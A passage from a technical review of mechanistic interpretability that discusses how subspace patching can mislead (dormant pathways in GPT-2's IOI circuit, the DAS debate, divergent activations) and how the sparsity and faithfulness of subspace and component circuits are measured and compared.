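NDM and the clustered features have nearly the same plain effect. NDM does better after correcting for the size or variance of the subspaces. This correction is reasonable because a large subspace can have a large effect just by holding more of the stream. The comparison is still somewhat biased towards NDM, since Huang and Hahn report its best settings on these same tests. NDM's plain score was 0.89 for the previous token in layer 4 but only 0.50 for the repeated name in layer 8, where the clustered features scored 0.74.

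Huang and Hahn also tried NDM on larger models, using prompts that contradict facts stored in the model, such as a text in which Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the answer from the text about 60% of the time. They then swapped in activations from a prompt with an invented name, for which the model has no stored facts. Swapping one 256-dimensional subspace in layer 11 raised the figure to 100%. A different swap, meant to disrupt copying from the text, had an effect in a 64-dimensional subspace but not in the 256-dimensional one. The model therefore seems to use different subspaces for stored facts and for facts from the text, although nobody has a detailed circuit for this task to check the result against.

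Huang and Hahn propose, as future work, circuits whose nodes are these subspaces. The weights would show which subspaces each head reads and writes, and a subspace that always carries the previous token, whatever that token is, would work like a variable in a program. The same graph would apply to every text, because neither the partition nor the weights depend on the prompt. Building it would require matching subspaces across layers, since NDM learns a new partition for each layer. Merging also starts from subspaces of at least 32 dimensions, so the one- or two-dimensional channels that Merullo and colleagues found would be hidden inside them. Huang and Hahn expect finer partitions to separate variables with only a few possible values, but they couldn't find a clear interpretation for some of the small subspaces they already have.

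## How a subspace intervention can mislead

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a researcher can change the signal in a subspace, see the output change as predicted, and wrongly conclude that the model uses this subspace to carry the signal. Such a patch can work by opening a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The model then behaves as if a variable had changed, even though the patched component never carried that variable.

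### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Their toy case is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden state is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2·h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The three coordinates behave differently:

| Coordinate | Varies with the input | Affects the output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Yes | No |
| h₂ | No, it is always 0 | Yes |
| h₃ | Yes | Yes |

Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

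Suppose x = 1 is the base and x = −1 is the source, and we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), rescaled to length one. The base state is (1, 0, 1) and the source state is (−1, 0, −1). Their readings along this direction are 0.707 and −0.707, so the patch adds −1.414 times the direction, which is (−1, −1, 0). The patched state is (0, −1, 1), and the output is 2·(−1) + 1 = −1. This matches the source's output, so the patch has its full effect even though h₃ keeps its base value. The effect comes entirely from h₂, which is never −1 on a real input.

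This can happen because a patch reads and writes along the same direction. Let d be a disconnected direction and m a dormant one, both of length one and at right angles to each other, and let v = (d + m)/√2. If Δ is the difference between the source and base activations, patching along v adds

(v·Δ)·v = ½·(d·Δ)·(d + m)

The term m·Δ is missing because activations don't vary along m. The part of the change along d has no effect on the output, which leaves ½·(d·Δ)·m. So the patch turns a difference along d into a change along m. Patching along either direction alone would not change the output.

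Ablation doesn't expose the problem in the toy case. Removing the direction (1, 1, 0) from the hidden state leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is 0. Keeping only that direction gives (x/2, x/2, 0), and the output is x. The direction therefore looks both necessary and sufficient, and a circuit built on it would be perfectly faithful.

### An MLP layer in the IOI task

The output matrix of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on the rest of the model. If the residual stream entering the layer carries some variable, the neuron activations will probably vary with it along some of these directions.

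Makelov and colleagues looked for this in the layer-8 MLP at the last token of IOI prompts. This MLP lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train a single direction in the layer's neurons so that swapping it would change which name the model chooses. They tested it on prompts with new names, objects, places and templates, and patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names.

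Their main measure is the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it)

An FLDD of 0% means no change, 100% means the two names have equal logits on average, and anything higher means the wrong name has the higher logit on average. Interchange accuracy here is the share of patches that make the model predict the wrong name.

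To check for a dormant pathway, they split each direction into the part that later components can read and the rest, and patched along the readable part alone. For the MLP direction, the readable part is whatever the output matrix doesn't cancel. They ran the same check on two directions in the residual stream after layer 8, where the readable part is whatever the queries of the three mover heads can read. They trained one with DAS. The other is the gradient of the mover heads' attention to the two names, the direction that shifts this attention most.

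| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-8 MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its readable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction in the stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |
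| Its readable part | 106.5% | 40.6% |

Swapping the activation along a single direction in the MLP removes almost half of the logit difference, while swapping the whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Removing the disconnected part of the direction also eliminates most of the effect. On normal prompts, the disconnected part distinguishes the two name orders much better than the readable part. The toy case shows the same pattern in a more extreme form.

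A further test suggests that the layer had not learned to carry position. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction in its neurons, with an even stronger effect. Widening the subspace to 100 dimensions doesn't solve the problem, since it made the effect slightly stronger. They expect such directions in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the stream.

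The directions in the stream pass the same check, keeping most of their effect when the researchers remove the unreadable part. The two directions also have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random ones, although one comes from the model's answers and the other from the mover heads' attention. Earlier components can pass signals on at this token only through the stream, so no signal can bypass the patch as it can with the MLP.

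Even so, the trained direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole stream, so some of its 140.7% may come from something other than position. When Wang and colleagues reversed only the position signal, the effect corresponded to an FLDD of about 128%.

### Changing a fact without finding it

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect in GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model. For a pair of facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Colosseum is in Rome", they trained one direction in an MLP layer to make the model give the second answer to the first prompt. Patching along these directions changed the answer, but patching along only their readable parts did not. Patching the whole MLP activation barely changed the difference between the two answers' logits.

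They also connected these patches to ROME, a method that edits a fact by adding a rank-1 term to an MLP's output matrix. In many of the model's middle layers, they could approximate the edit by removing an activation's component along one direction. They measured success with the rewrite score, which is 1 if the model becomes certain of the new answer and 0 if the new answer's probability doesn't change. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every score fell below 0.001.

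This would explain the earlier finding that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't seem to store it. If the edit can create its own pathway, its success in a layer isn't evidence that the layer stores the fact.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a good description of what the network represents can include those directions. In their view, requiring a faithful direction to have no such disconnected part would rule out many legitimate representations. Geiger, the first author of the original DAS paper, is also an author of the later conference version of Makelov and colleagues' paper.

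They try to show this with the toy case, where the faithful direction (0, 0, 1) splits into an unreadable part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a readable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the readable part produces only 20% of the effect, so the check would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

This calculation leaves the readable part at its original length of 0.45, while a patch along a direction uses a vector of length one. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but it removes the discrepancy, because the rescaled vector produces the full effect. Even with rescaling, the toy case is too small for the check to distinguish a faithful direction from an illusory one. The output is a single number, so the hidden state has only one readable direction, and the readable part of (1, 1, 0) points the same way and also produces the full effect.

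Makelov and colleagues themselves point out that the labels in the toy case are arbitrary. One can describe the hidden state with three other perpendicular directions:

- (1, 1, 0) varies and affects the output.
- (1, −1, 2) varies but has no effect.
- (1, −1, −1) has an effect but never varies.

In this description, (1, 1, 0) is the faithful direction. The network's behaviour favours neither description. This part of the disagreement is about definitions, and Wu and colleagues have a good case.

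In a transformer, the parts are less arbitrary. Redescribing the illusory direction in layer 8 as the faithful one would require mixing the MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses it. These are separate parts of a circuit, so whether position information reaches the mover heads through the MLP is a factual question. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got an interchange accuracy of about 4% for the MLP's neurons and 70% for the residual stream after layer 8, close to the original figures. Like the original group, they concluded that the MLP carries hardly any position information.

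Wu and colleagues and Makelov and colleagues disagree about whether the 46.7% matters. Wu and colleagues consider 4% interchange accuracy a failure to find anything, so a researcher who used this measure, the usual one, would not have been misled. They also show how FLDD can exaggerate. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, FLDD is about 50% although almost nothing has changed. But the model gives the right name much better odds on IOI. The logit difference there is about 3.5, which means odds of about 33 to 1, and an FLDD of 46.7% lowers them to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often share a signal, and that three with an effect of this size would together reliably change the answer. A component that carries only part of a signal could easily have a large FLDD and an interchange accuracy near zero.

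The repeated experiment supports this last point. The attention output of layer 8 gave an interchange accuracy of about 48%, but each head in the layer gave 0% on its own, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together gave less than 20%. Judged by interchange accuracy alone, neither head would seem to carry the position signal, so we can't conclude from an accuracy near zero that a component is irrelevant.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. DAS trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so the direction may not work for any other pair. The matching algorithm is also trivial, since it always returns the source's answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how often a properly trained and tested direction would mislead. But their objection doesn't explain why changing a single direction changed the answer when replacing the whole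 activation had almost no effect.

### Directions derived from the weights

The inhibition directions come from composition scores rather than from training on answers. Patching them gave an FLDD of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%. Merullo and colleagues compare these results with 111.5% and 45.1% for a directly optimised vector, and −8% and 0% for a baseline.

The baseline, a patch of the whole layer-8 MLP, is easy to beat because nobody expected that MLP to carry position. The figures of 111.5% and 45.1% are for the gradient direction, which Makelov and colleagues calculated from the mover heads' attention. The direction they trained on the model's answers reached 140.7% and 74.8%. Both directions also capture what all earlier components write to the residual stream, while Merullo and colleagues patched only the inhibition channel, so 97.5% is a large effect for such a restricted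 patch.

A large effect alone doesn't rule out an illusory direction, because illusory directions can have large effects too. Deriving the directions from weights avoids one source of error, since no training process has searched for a mixture that changes the answer. The signals also vary on unedited prompts depending on which name the model should avoid, so the directions as a whole aren't dormant.

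But a dormant pathway is still possible. Mover head 9.9 can read only part of each inhibition direction, and other terms in the same inhibition head might normally cancel that part by writing the opposite amount along it. Patching one term would then disrupt the cancellation and produce an effect that the head as a whole never has. A composition score for one term can't detect this. Deleting the term or keeping only that term can't rule it out either, because the toy case passes both tests. Merullo and colleagues don't report the split into readable and unreadable parts that would address this directly.

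The best evidence in their favour comes from patching whole heads. Wang and colleagues found a strong position signal when they patched the full outputs of the inhibition heads, whereas patching the whole MLP in layer 8 had no such effect. The inhibition heads therefore very likely carry position to the mover heads, but it remains uncertain whether the signal lies exactly in the four rank-1 terms.

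### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if DAS may use any invertible transformation instead of a rotation, then under fairly weak assumptions some transformation will match any neural network to any algorithm. The assumptions are roughly that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation exists for every possible output.

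A subspace intervention can succeed even if the network never calculates the algorithm's variable, because the transformation can calculate it instead. If every input leaves a distinct activation, a flexible enough transformation can identify the input, calculate the variable and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse transformation can map the result to an activation that leads to the required output.

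Sutter and colleagues tested this on language models with random weights, which can't do the IOI task. Their non-linear transformations still reached 100% interchange accuracy. In small random networks, they got over 80% on the task of comparing pairs of objects that Geiger and colleagues had used to introduce DAS. In trained networks, the original experiments had matched the first layer to the algorithm more easily than later layers, but this difference disappeared with more powerful transformations.

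Simpler transformations became sufficient as training progressed, so the complexity of the transformation is informative. It is hard to decide how much complexity to allow, because allowing only linear transformations could miss variables that a model stores non-linearly, while every hypothesis succeeds if complexity is unlimited.

A subspace edge uses a fixed linear projection, so the proof doesn't apply to it. But linearity isn't a complete safeguard, because Makelov and colleagues found a misleading direction even in an MLP with random weights. That direction could still affect the output through the trained weights in the rest of the model, whereas Sutter and colleagues needed no trained weights.

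### Activations that the model never produces

No input can produce the patched state (0, −1, 1) in the toy case. Makelov and colleagues' example is therefore a special case of a wider problem, that interventions can create activations that don't occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues examine this problem in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a class's natural activations fill a disc of radius r. With coordinates measured from the centre, combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and well outside the disc. The same problem arises for almost every shape except a box aligned with the swapped coordinates.

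Grant and colleagues tested three common intervention methods, including Boundless DAS, and found that each method's altered activations differed from natural ones more than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. This difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive.

They give a small example with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. The network chooses class A if any unit is active. The third unit is inactive for every natural example of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes to one example of class B changes the decision to A, but only because it activates the third unit. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would consider the edit a success. In an extended version, the same edit gives class A in some contexts and an unrelated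 class C in others, so testing it in one context could miss the problem.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often training finds such pathways when they exist. They planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models that stayed silent on every benchmark prompt. Switching them off after a successful patch then showed whether the patch had relied on them. The tasks were choosing a pronoun of the right gender and making a verb agree with its subject. They trained DAS on the residual stream of the altered models. The table gives the share of its successes in which the planted pathway supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers, for the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons outside their normal range:

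| Model | Pronoun task | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

Training uses a shortcut when it is easier than the model's own mechanism. On verb agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong, training mostly did not use the planted pathways.

Measuring how far a patched activation was from natural ones was a poor way to detect misleading successes. On the pronoun task, successes that relied on a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's decision, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

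A test that looks at later layers worked better. It reruns the patched model with each later MLP neuron limited to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. Its score is how often it ranked a successful patch that needed a planted pathway above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

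These results don't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard patches failed the test. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of the remaining successes on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B depended on neurons outside their normal range. The low rates are reassuring about patches in the residual stream, but the test would miss nearly all pathways that keep each neuron within its range. It also doesn't cover pathways through attention, or patches inside an MLP layer, such as the misleading patch in the IOI task.

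### Checks for a subspace edge

A proposed edge from one component to another allows a more direct test than a patch on the whole stream. Let Δ be the difference between the sender's outputs on the two prompts, and W the receiver's query, key or value matrix. Apart from the layer-normalisation scale, what the receiver gets from the sender splits into

W·Δ = W·P·Δ + W·(I − P)·Δ

If W·P·Δ is large but W·Δ is close to zero, the rest of the sender's output normally cancels the proposed signal. The edge then exists only when an experimenter separates the two parts. A whole-output patch can also have little effect because the sender carries two real signals that oppose each other, so the prompts should differ only in the variable under test.

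The readable part of the subspace, with its directions rescaled to length one, should reproduce most of the effect when patched alone. It should also change with the variable on unedited prompts. This check is most informative when the receiver reads many dimensions, unlike in the toy case. For an edge into one head, success should again be measured at the receiver, not at the final answer.

A learned subspace needs additional controls. Training and test prompts should use different names and templates, because Makelov and colleagues found that DAS can overfit when the training data contain only a few names. The same training procedure should also be run on a sender with random weights, where it should fail. Reporting FLDD together with interchange accuracy lets readers tell a partial effect from a complete one.

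The edit should also use signal values that occur on real prompts, and its effect should persist when later neurons stay within their natural ranges. Grant and colleagues propose a training penalty that pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the intended values. In the Boundless DAS experiment on Alpaca, a small penalty made the patched activations more natural without reducing accuracy. Liu and Chen penalised unnatural activity in later layers of GPT-2. On the pronoun task with planted pathways, the share of successes that relied mainly on the planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. When they also stopped DAS from using the directions that carry the real signal, over 90% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways, so a penalty can't replace the other checks.

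## Are subspace circuits sparser or more faithful?

The same subspace circuit can be much sparser or much larger than a component circuit, depending on what is counted. Researchers have measured the faithfulness of subspace circuits in several ways, and most of the results can't be compared with each other or with those for component circuits.

### Counting edges, dimensions and bits

GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The later head in each pair has query, key and value inputs, so there are 28,512 possible edges between heads. Splitting both ends of an edge into 64 singular directions turns it into 64 × 64, or 4,096, possible links, which makes about 117 million across the whole model.

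As *MechRL* (2026) notes, the granularity of such a graph is a modelling choice. That choice also affects how sparse a circuit appears when sparsity is measured as the percentage of possible connections it keeps. Suppose one circuit keeps 1,000 whole edges and another keeps 1,000 links between single directions. The first keeps 3.5% of all possible edges, and the second keeps 0.0009% of all possible links. The second is 4,096 times sparser by percentage, even though both have the same number of connections.

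Published percentages have the same problem because they are shares of different totals. Li and Subramani built circuits from the top 10% of nodes, using either components or MLP neurons as the nodes. Their models have 234 to 1,188 components, so a component circuit for one example had about 23 to 119 nodes. The same models have at least 229,376 MLP neurons, so a neuron circuit had about 23,000 nodes or more. Ahmad and colleagues give two figures for the share of directions their IOI masks remove, 91.3% and 98.7%. These differ only because the first is out of 37,020 directions and the second is out of about 240,000.

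Counting dimensions avoids some of this. A whole edge between two heads passes up to 64 dimensions, so 1,000 of them pass up to 64,000, while 1,000 single-direction links pass 1,000. But this count can also mislead, because a budget of 64,000 dimensions is enough to keep two dimensions on every one of the 28,512 edges. The resulting graph would hardly be a circuit, since it cuts no edges.

A third option is to count the bits needed to tell someone who already has the model which circuit is meant. Choosing k items out of N takes

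bits = log₂(number of ways to choose k items from N)

Specifying which 1,000 of the 28,512 edges are in the circuit takes about 6,200 bits. Picking one of the 4,096 links within each of those edges adds 12 bits per edge, which brings the total to about 18,200 bits.

Singular directions need no further specification, since anyone with the weights can compute them. Learned directions have to be written out, and a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes k·(d − k) numbers to specify. One direction in the 64-dimensional space that a head can write to therefore takes 63 numbers, or 504 bits at 8 bits per number.

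| Circuit between heads in GPT-2 small | Share of candidates kept | Dimensions passed | Bits to state it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 whole edges | 3.5% | Up to 64,000 | 6,200 |
| 1,000 links between singular directions | 0.0009% | 1,000 | 18,200 |
| 1,000 edges with one learned direction each | No fixed number of candidates | 1,000 | 510,000 |

The choice of 8 bits is arbitrary, and coarser rounding might work nearly as well. But the number of bits needed grows quickly with width. The subspaces that Boundless DAS found in Alpaca have roughly 200 to 400 of 4,096 dimensions, so each takes between 0.8 and 1.5 million numbers to specify.

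The 12 extra bits identify which direction carries the signal, which is the information the method is supposed to provide, so the longer description isn't a fault in itself. But because of those bits, keeping a tiny fraction of the links is no evidence of a simpler explanation. The 6,200 bits that specify 1,000 whole edges would specify only about 310 links.

The same arithmetic applies to real circuits. The IOI masks of Ahmad and colleagues keep about 3,200 of 37,020 directions, and specifying which ones takes about 15,800 bits, not counting the fractional mask values. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a component circuit for IOI in GPT-2 with 1,158 of the model's edges, which takes about 7,200 bits to specify. An ACC++ trace in GPT-2 small has 154 edges on average, each labelled with a direction, and takes about 2,100 bits plus the bits for token positions.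 But each trace covers only one prompt, so a set of traces for a whole task would be compact only if the prompts shared most of their edges.

The size of a circuit means little unless we know how well it works. Chen and colleagues also report a circuit for IOI with only three edges, which takes about 42 bits to describe and would rank first for the task if we compared circuits by size alone.

Even for one model and one method, the size depends heavily on the required faithfulness. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) measured this on IOI, comparing a standard model with 144 heads and 12 MLP layers to an adversarially trained one:

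| Faithfulness required | Edges, standard model | Edges, adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At the 95% target, the standard model needed about half of its 32,491 edges. But at 70% it needed fewer edges than the adversarially trained model, and at 80 to 85% the two were tied. The experiment tried only certain circuit sizes, so slightly smaller circuits may also reach these targets. A comparison between subspace and component circuits could also reverse depending on the target, so it should cover a range of them.

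### What the studies measured

A subspace circuit passes on less of the clean signal than a component circuit with the same edges. It can be more faithful only if the part it leaves out would have made the circuit behave less like the model. This could happen when one head normally cancels part of another head's output and the circuit includes only one of the two. In most cases, narrowing an edge should reduce faithfulness somewhat. The stronger argument for subspaces is that they lose little faithfulness, or that narrower edges let the circuit include more of them within the same budget.

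None of the subspace studies tested this directly. The main results for IOI in GPT-2 small are:

| Study | What it measured | Result | Valid comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franco and colleagues | Signals removed to bring a head's attention below a threshold | 154 edges per prompt | ACC's 639 edges, roughly, since the two stop at different points |
| Ahmad and colleagues | KL divergence of the masked model | 0.21 | No component circuit measured in the same way |
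| Merullo and colleagues | Interchange accuracy when patching the inhibition channel | 35% | Other patches on this task |
| Merullo and colleagues | Fall in logit difference under the same patch | 97.5% | Other patches on this task |
| Wang and colleagues | Logit difference when only 26 whole heads are kept | 87% of the full model's | Other circuits tested with the same mean ablation |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy when only 1,158 whole edges are kept | 100% | Other circuits tested with zero ablation |

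The last two rows of the table are for component circuits, and none of its subspace results use the same test. ACC, the baseline for ACC++, is also a subspace method, so the drop from 639 edges to 154 doesn't show that subspace circuits are smaller than component circuits.

The patching results also measure something different from the last two rows. Patching the inhibition channel changes one signal while the rest of the model keeps working, including the mover heads that copy a name. Wang et al. and Chen et al. instead removed the contribution of the rest of the model. A channel can have a large effect when patched even if it is useless without the rest of the model.

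Even in the same experiment, a circuit can look faithful by logit difference but not by KL divergence. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 40% and "John" 1%, while a circuit gives them 4% and 0.1%. The ratio is 40 to 1 in both cases, so the logit difference is the same. But the circuit has moved most of the two names' probability to other words. If those words keep the same relative probabilities as in the full model, the KL divergence is about 0.66, three times the value for the masked model.

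The choice of ablation affects the score as well. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common definition:

faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)

Each term is a logit difference, and "empty" means the model with every component replaced by its value on a counterfactual prompt. The full model's logit difference on IOI is 3.56. If the counterfactual prompt contains three unrelated names, the empty value should be near 0. If it makes the other name the right answer, the empty value should be near −3.56. A circuit with a logit difference of 1.78 would then score 0.50 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. In practice, the circuit's logit difference would also change with the ablation. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026)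 cites earlier work in which switching the ablation reversed the ranking of discovery methods.

### The missing matched comparison

The most useful evidence would come from comparing subspace methods with the standard methods for finding component circuits. ACDC tests edges one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every edge from gradients, and edge pruning trains a mask over the edges. A limited search found no study that compares any of these with a subspace method on the same task, with the same ablation and budget.

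The closest comparison is from Franco and colleagues, who measured how well ACC++ circuits overlap with published reference circuits and showed the results next to earlier figures for all three kinds of method. But the overlap score measures structure, not faithfulness. The reference circuits also consist of whole components, so a method gets credit for including the right head but not for finding the right direction in it. Ahmad and colleagues make an even looser comparison with ACDC, noting only that known IOI heads tend to have high mask values.

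Shared tools don't yet compare subspace circuits directly with component circuits. The MIB benchmark tests component circuits and learned subspaces in separate parts with separate measures. The toolkit by Seth and colleagues puts thirteen discovery algorithms into a common format, but the format stores scores for nodes or neurons, and none of the algorithms splits an edge into subspaces.

A matched comparison would have to test both circuits edge by edge, because keeping every outgoing edge of the chosen components can greatly inflate a circuit's accuracy, as Makou and colleagues found. The masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained have a similar advantage, because each direction they keep still feeds every later component. Their KL divergence of 0.21 would probably rise if they kept only selected edges.

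The two circuits also need the same budget. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) shows that this can matter even among component methods. It compares a graph-learning method with ACDC and two forms of attribution patching on models with known circuits. The methods ranked edges about equally well over all cut-offs, but the graph-learning method recovered fewer of the true edges than the others when circuits could be no larger than the true one. For subspaces, the budget could be in dimensions or in bits, and the result may depend on the choice, so it would be best to report both.

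Training is harder to match across methods. A mask over GPT-2 small's component edges has 32,491 adjustable numbers, close to the 37,020 in the SVD masks, but learning one direction for every edge between heads would add about 1.8 million. With that many, a method could fit the training prompts without finding anything the model uses on other prompts, so testing on new names and templates matters even more. Edge pruning also rounds fractional mask values to 0 or 1, while the SVD masks keep them, so a comparison should apply the same rule to both.

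Random subspaces of the same dimension are another necessary control, but they must be chosen carefully. A random direction in the 768-dimensional stream has on average only a twelfth of its squared length in the 64 dimensions that a given head can write, so it is easy to beat. Random directions chosen within those 64 dimensions, and matched for the size of the signal they carry, would be a harder control. Li and Subramani apply a similar idea to components when they compare removing a circuit with removing a random set that has the same number of heads and MLP layers.

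Interpreting faithfulness scores also requires a comparison with random circuits. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that randomly constructed circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 for faithfulness on two sets of multiple-choice questions, where one might expect 0. A subspace circuit that scores 0.2 on such a task might therefore have captured none of the model's computation.

### More than one faithful circuit

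Even a successful matched comparison wouldn't show that the winning circuit is the mechanism the model uses. Chen and colleagues searched for a circuit for IOI, then searched again with a penalty on every edge they had already found. The results were:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges kept | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy with all other edges set to zero | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the remaining edges without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

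The two circuits share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total. This overlap is very small, though roughly twice the about 46 edges that two random circuits of these sizes would share. When the researchers extended the search to 20 circuits, the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. No single edge in the three-edge circuit was indispensable, because the search could find good circuits without it.

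The accuracy test may be part of the explanation. It requires only that the right name be more likely than the wrong one, and setting thousands of edges to zero puts the model in a state it never normally enters. A test that compared the full output distributions might rule out many of these circuits. Chen and colleagues argue instead that the number of possible subgraphs grows so quickly with model size that many of them will support the same task with little overlap.

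If that argument is right, finer edges should make the problem worse, because there are far more combinations of 117 million links than of 28,512 edges. There are already signs of redundancy inside single heads. In head 6.9 of GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues measured how strongly several QK terms respond to the last two digits of the starting year in the Greater-Than task:

| Term | Average score for the digits | Prompts on which the digits score highest | Mask |
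|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.3 | 83.3% | Near 0 |
| 18 | 4.7 | 83.3% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 66.7% | 0.99 |

The three terms respond to the digits about equally strongly, but training kept one almost completely and removed another. A different training run might keep or remove different terms. Comparing the masks from several runs would show how stable the selection is.

Different structures can also perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on their copying task with words of different frequencies and obtained 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger. But edges specific to one frequency band also helped on the others, and in the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. These tests can detect a difference, as they did in small transformers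 that the researchers trained on a task with two rules that used different components.

This weakens the conclusion of Franco and colleagues that GPT-2 uses different upstream mechanisms for the two name orders in IOI. They grouped traces by structure, and similar structural differences turned out not to matter in Pythia. The test that Makou and colleagues used would help here too, by checking whether the edges found for one name order work for the other. But Makou and colleagues compared only edges between whole components, so their result doesn't rule out real differences between directions inside a component.

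### One circuit can hide several mechanisms

A single circuit can also combine mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts. Rai and colleagues tested this with two tasks in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One was addition, and the other was recalling which object is in which box. They searched for circuits with 5% of the model's edges on each task separately and on an equal mixture of both:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
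|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is at least as faithful as each specialised circuit, so its faithfulness score can't be used to tell that it contains two mechanisms. It shares 15% of its edges with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the boxes circuit, and 28% with both.

Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task, such as IOI with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants transferred in both directions. For IOI in GPT-2 small, six of the seven pairs transferred in only one direction and one in neither.

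SVD masks trained on a mixed set of prompts could combine mechanisms in the same way, by keeping the directions needed for each one. A learned subspace could also combine them if it became wide enough to hold several signals. Tracing one prompt at a time avoids the mixing, but someone then has to decide which traces to group together. The transfer test would also work for making that decision.

### Specificity to the task

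Component circuits also tend to be poorly matched to their tasks. Li and Subramani found that a circuit can depend more on the discovery method than on the task. With their main attribution method, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical. On the same task, the circuits from that method and a second attribution method overlapped by only 0.23.

Whole MLP layers account for much of the overlap between tasks. In the two Gemma 2 models, they make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits from the main method. A layer that processes every token is likely to appear in almost any circuit. Subspaces are therefore worth trying, because two tasks might use different directions in the same MLP layer.

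Ahmad and colleagues already have masks for three tasks in GPT-2 small, so comparing those masks would be a simple first test. Some overlap is certain, because they found that the term in head 9.6 that detects the start of the text behaves the same way across tasks, as does the term that separates names from actions. Both terms are plausible parts of an IOI circuit, but neither is specific to IOI.

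A proper test of specificity would remove the directions found for one task and measure the damage to that task and to other tasks. Removing one direction usually does less damage than removing a whole head, so little damage to the other tasks isn't enough to show specificity. The damage to the circuit's own task also has to be much larger than the damage to the others, and larger than the damage from removing random directions of equal size.

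### Circuits of learned features

Circuits built from sparse features also use directions as their units. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder similarly uses a small number of active features to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. In these circuits, the nodes are features instead of heads and layers.

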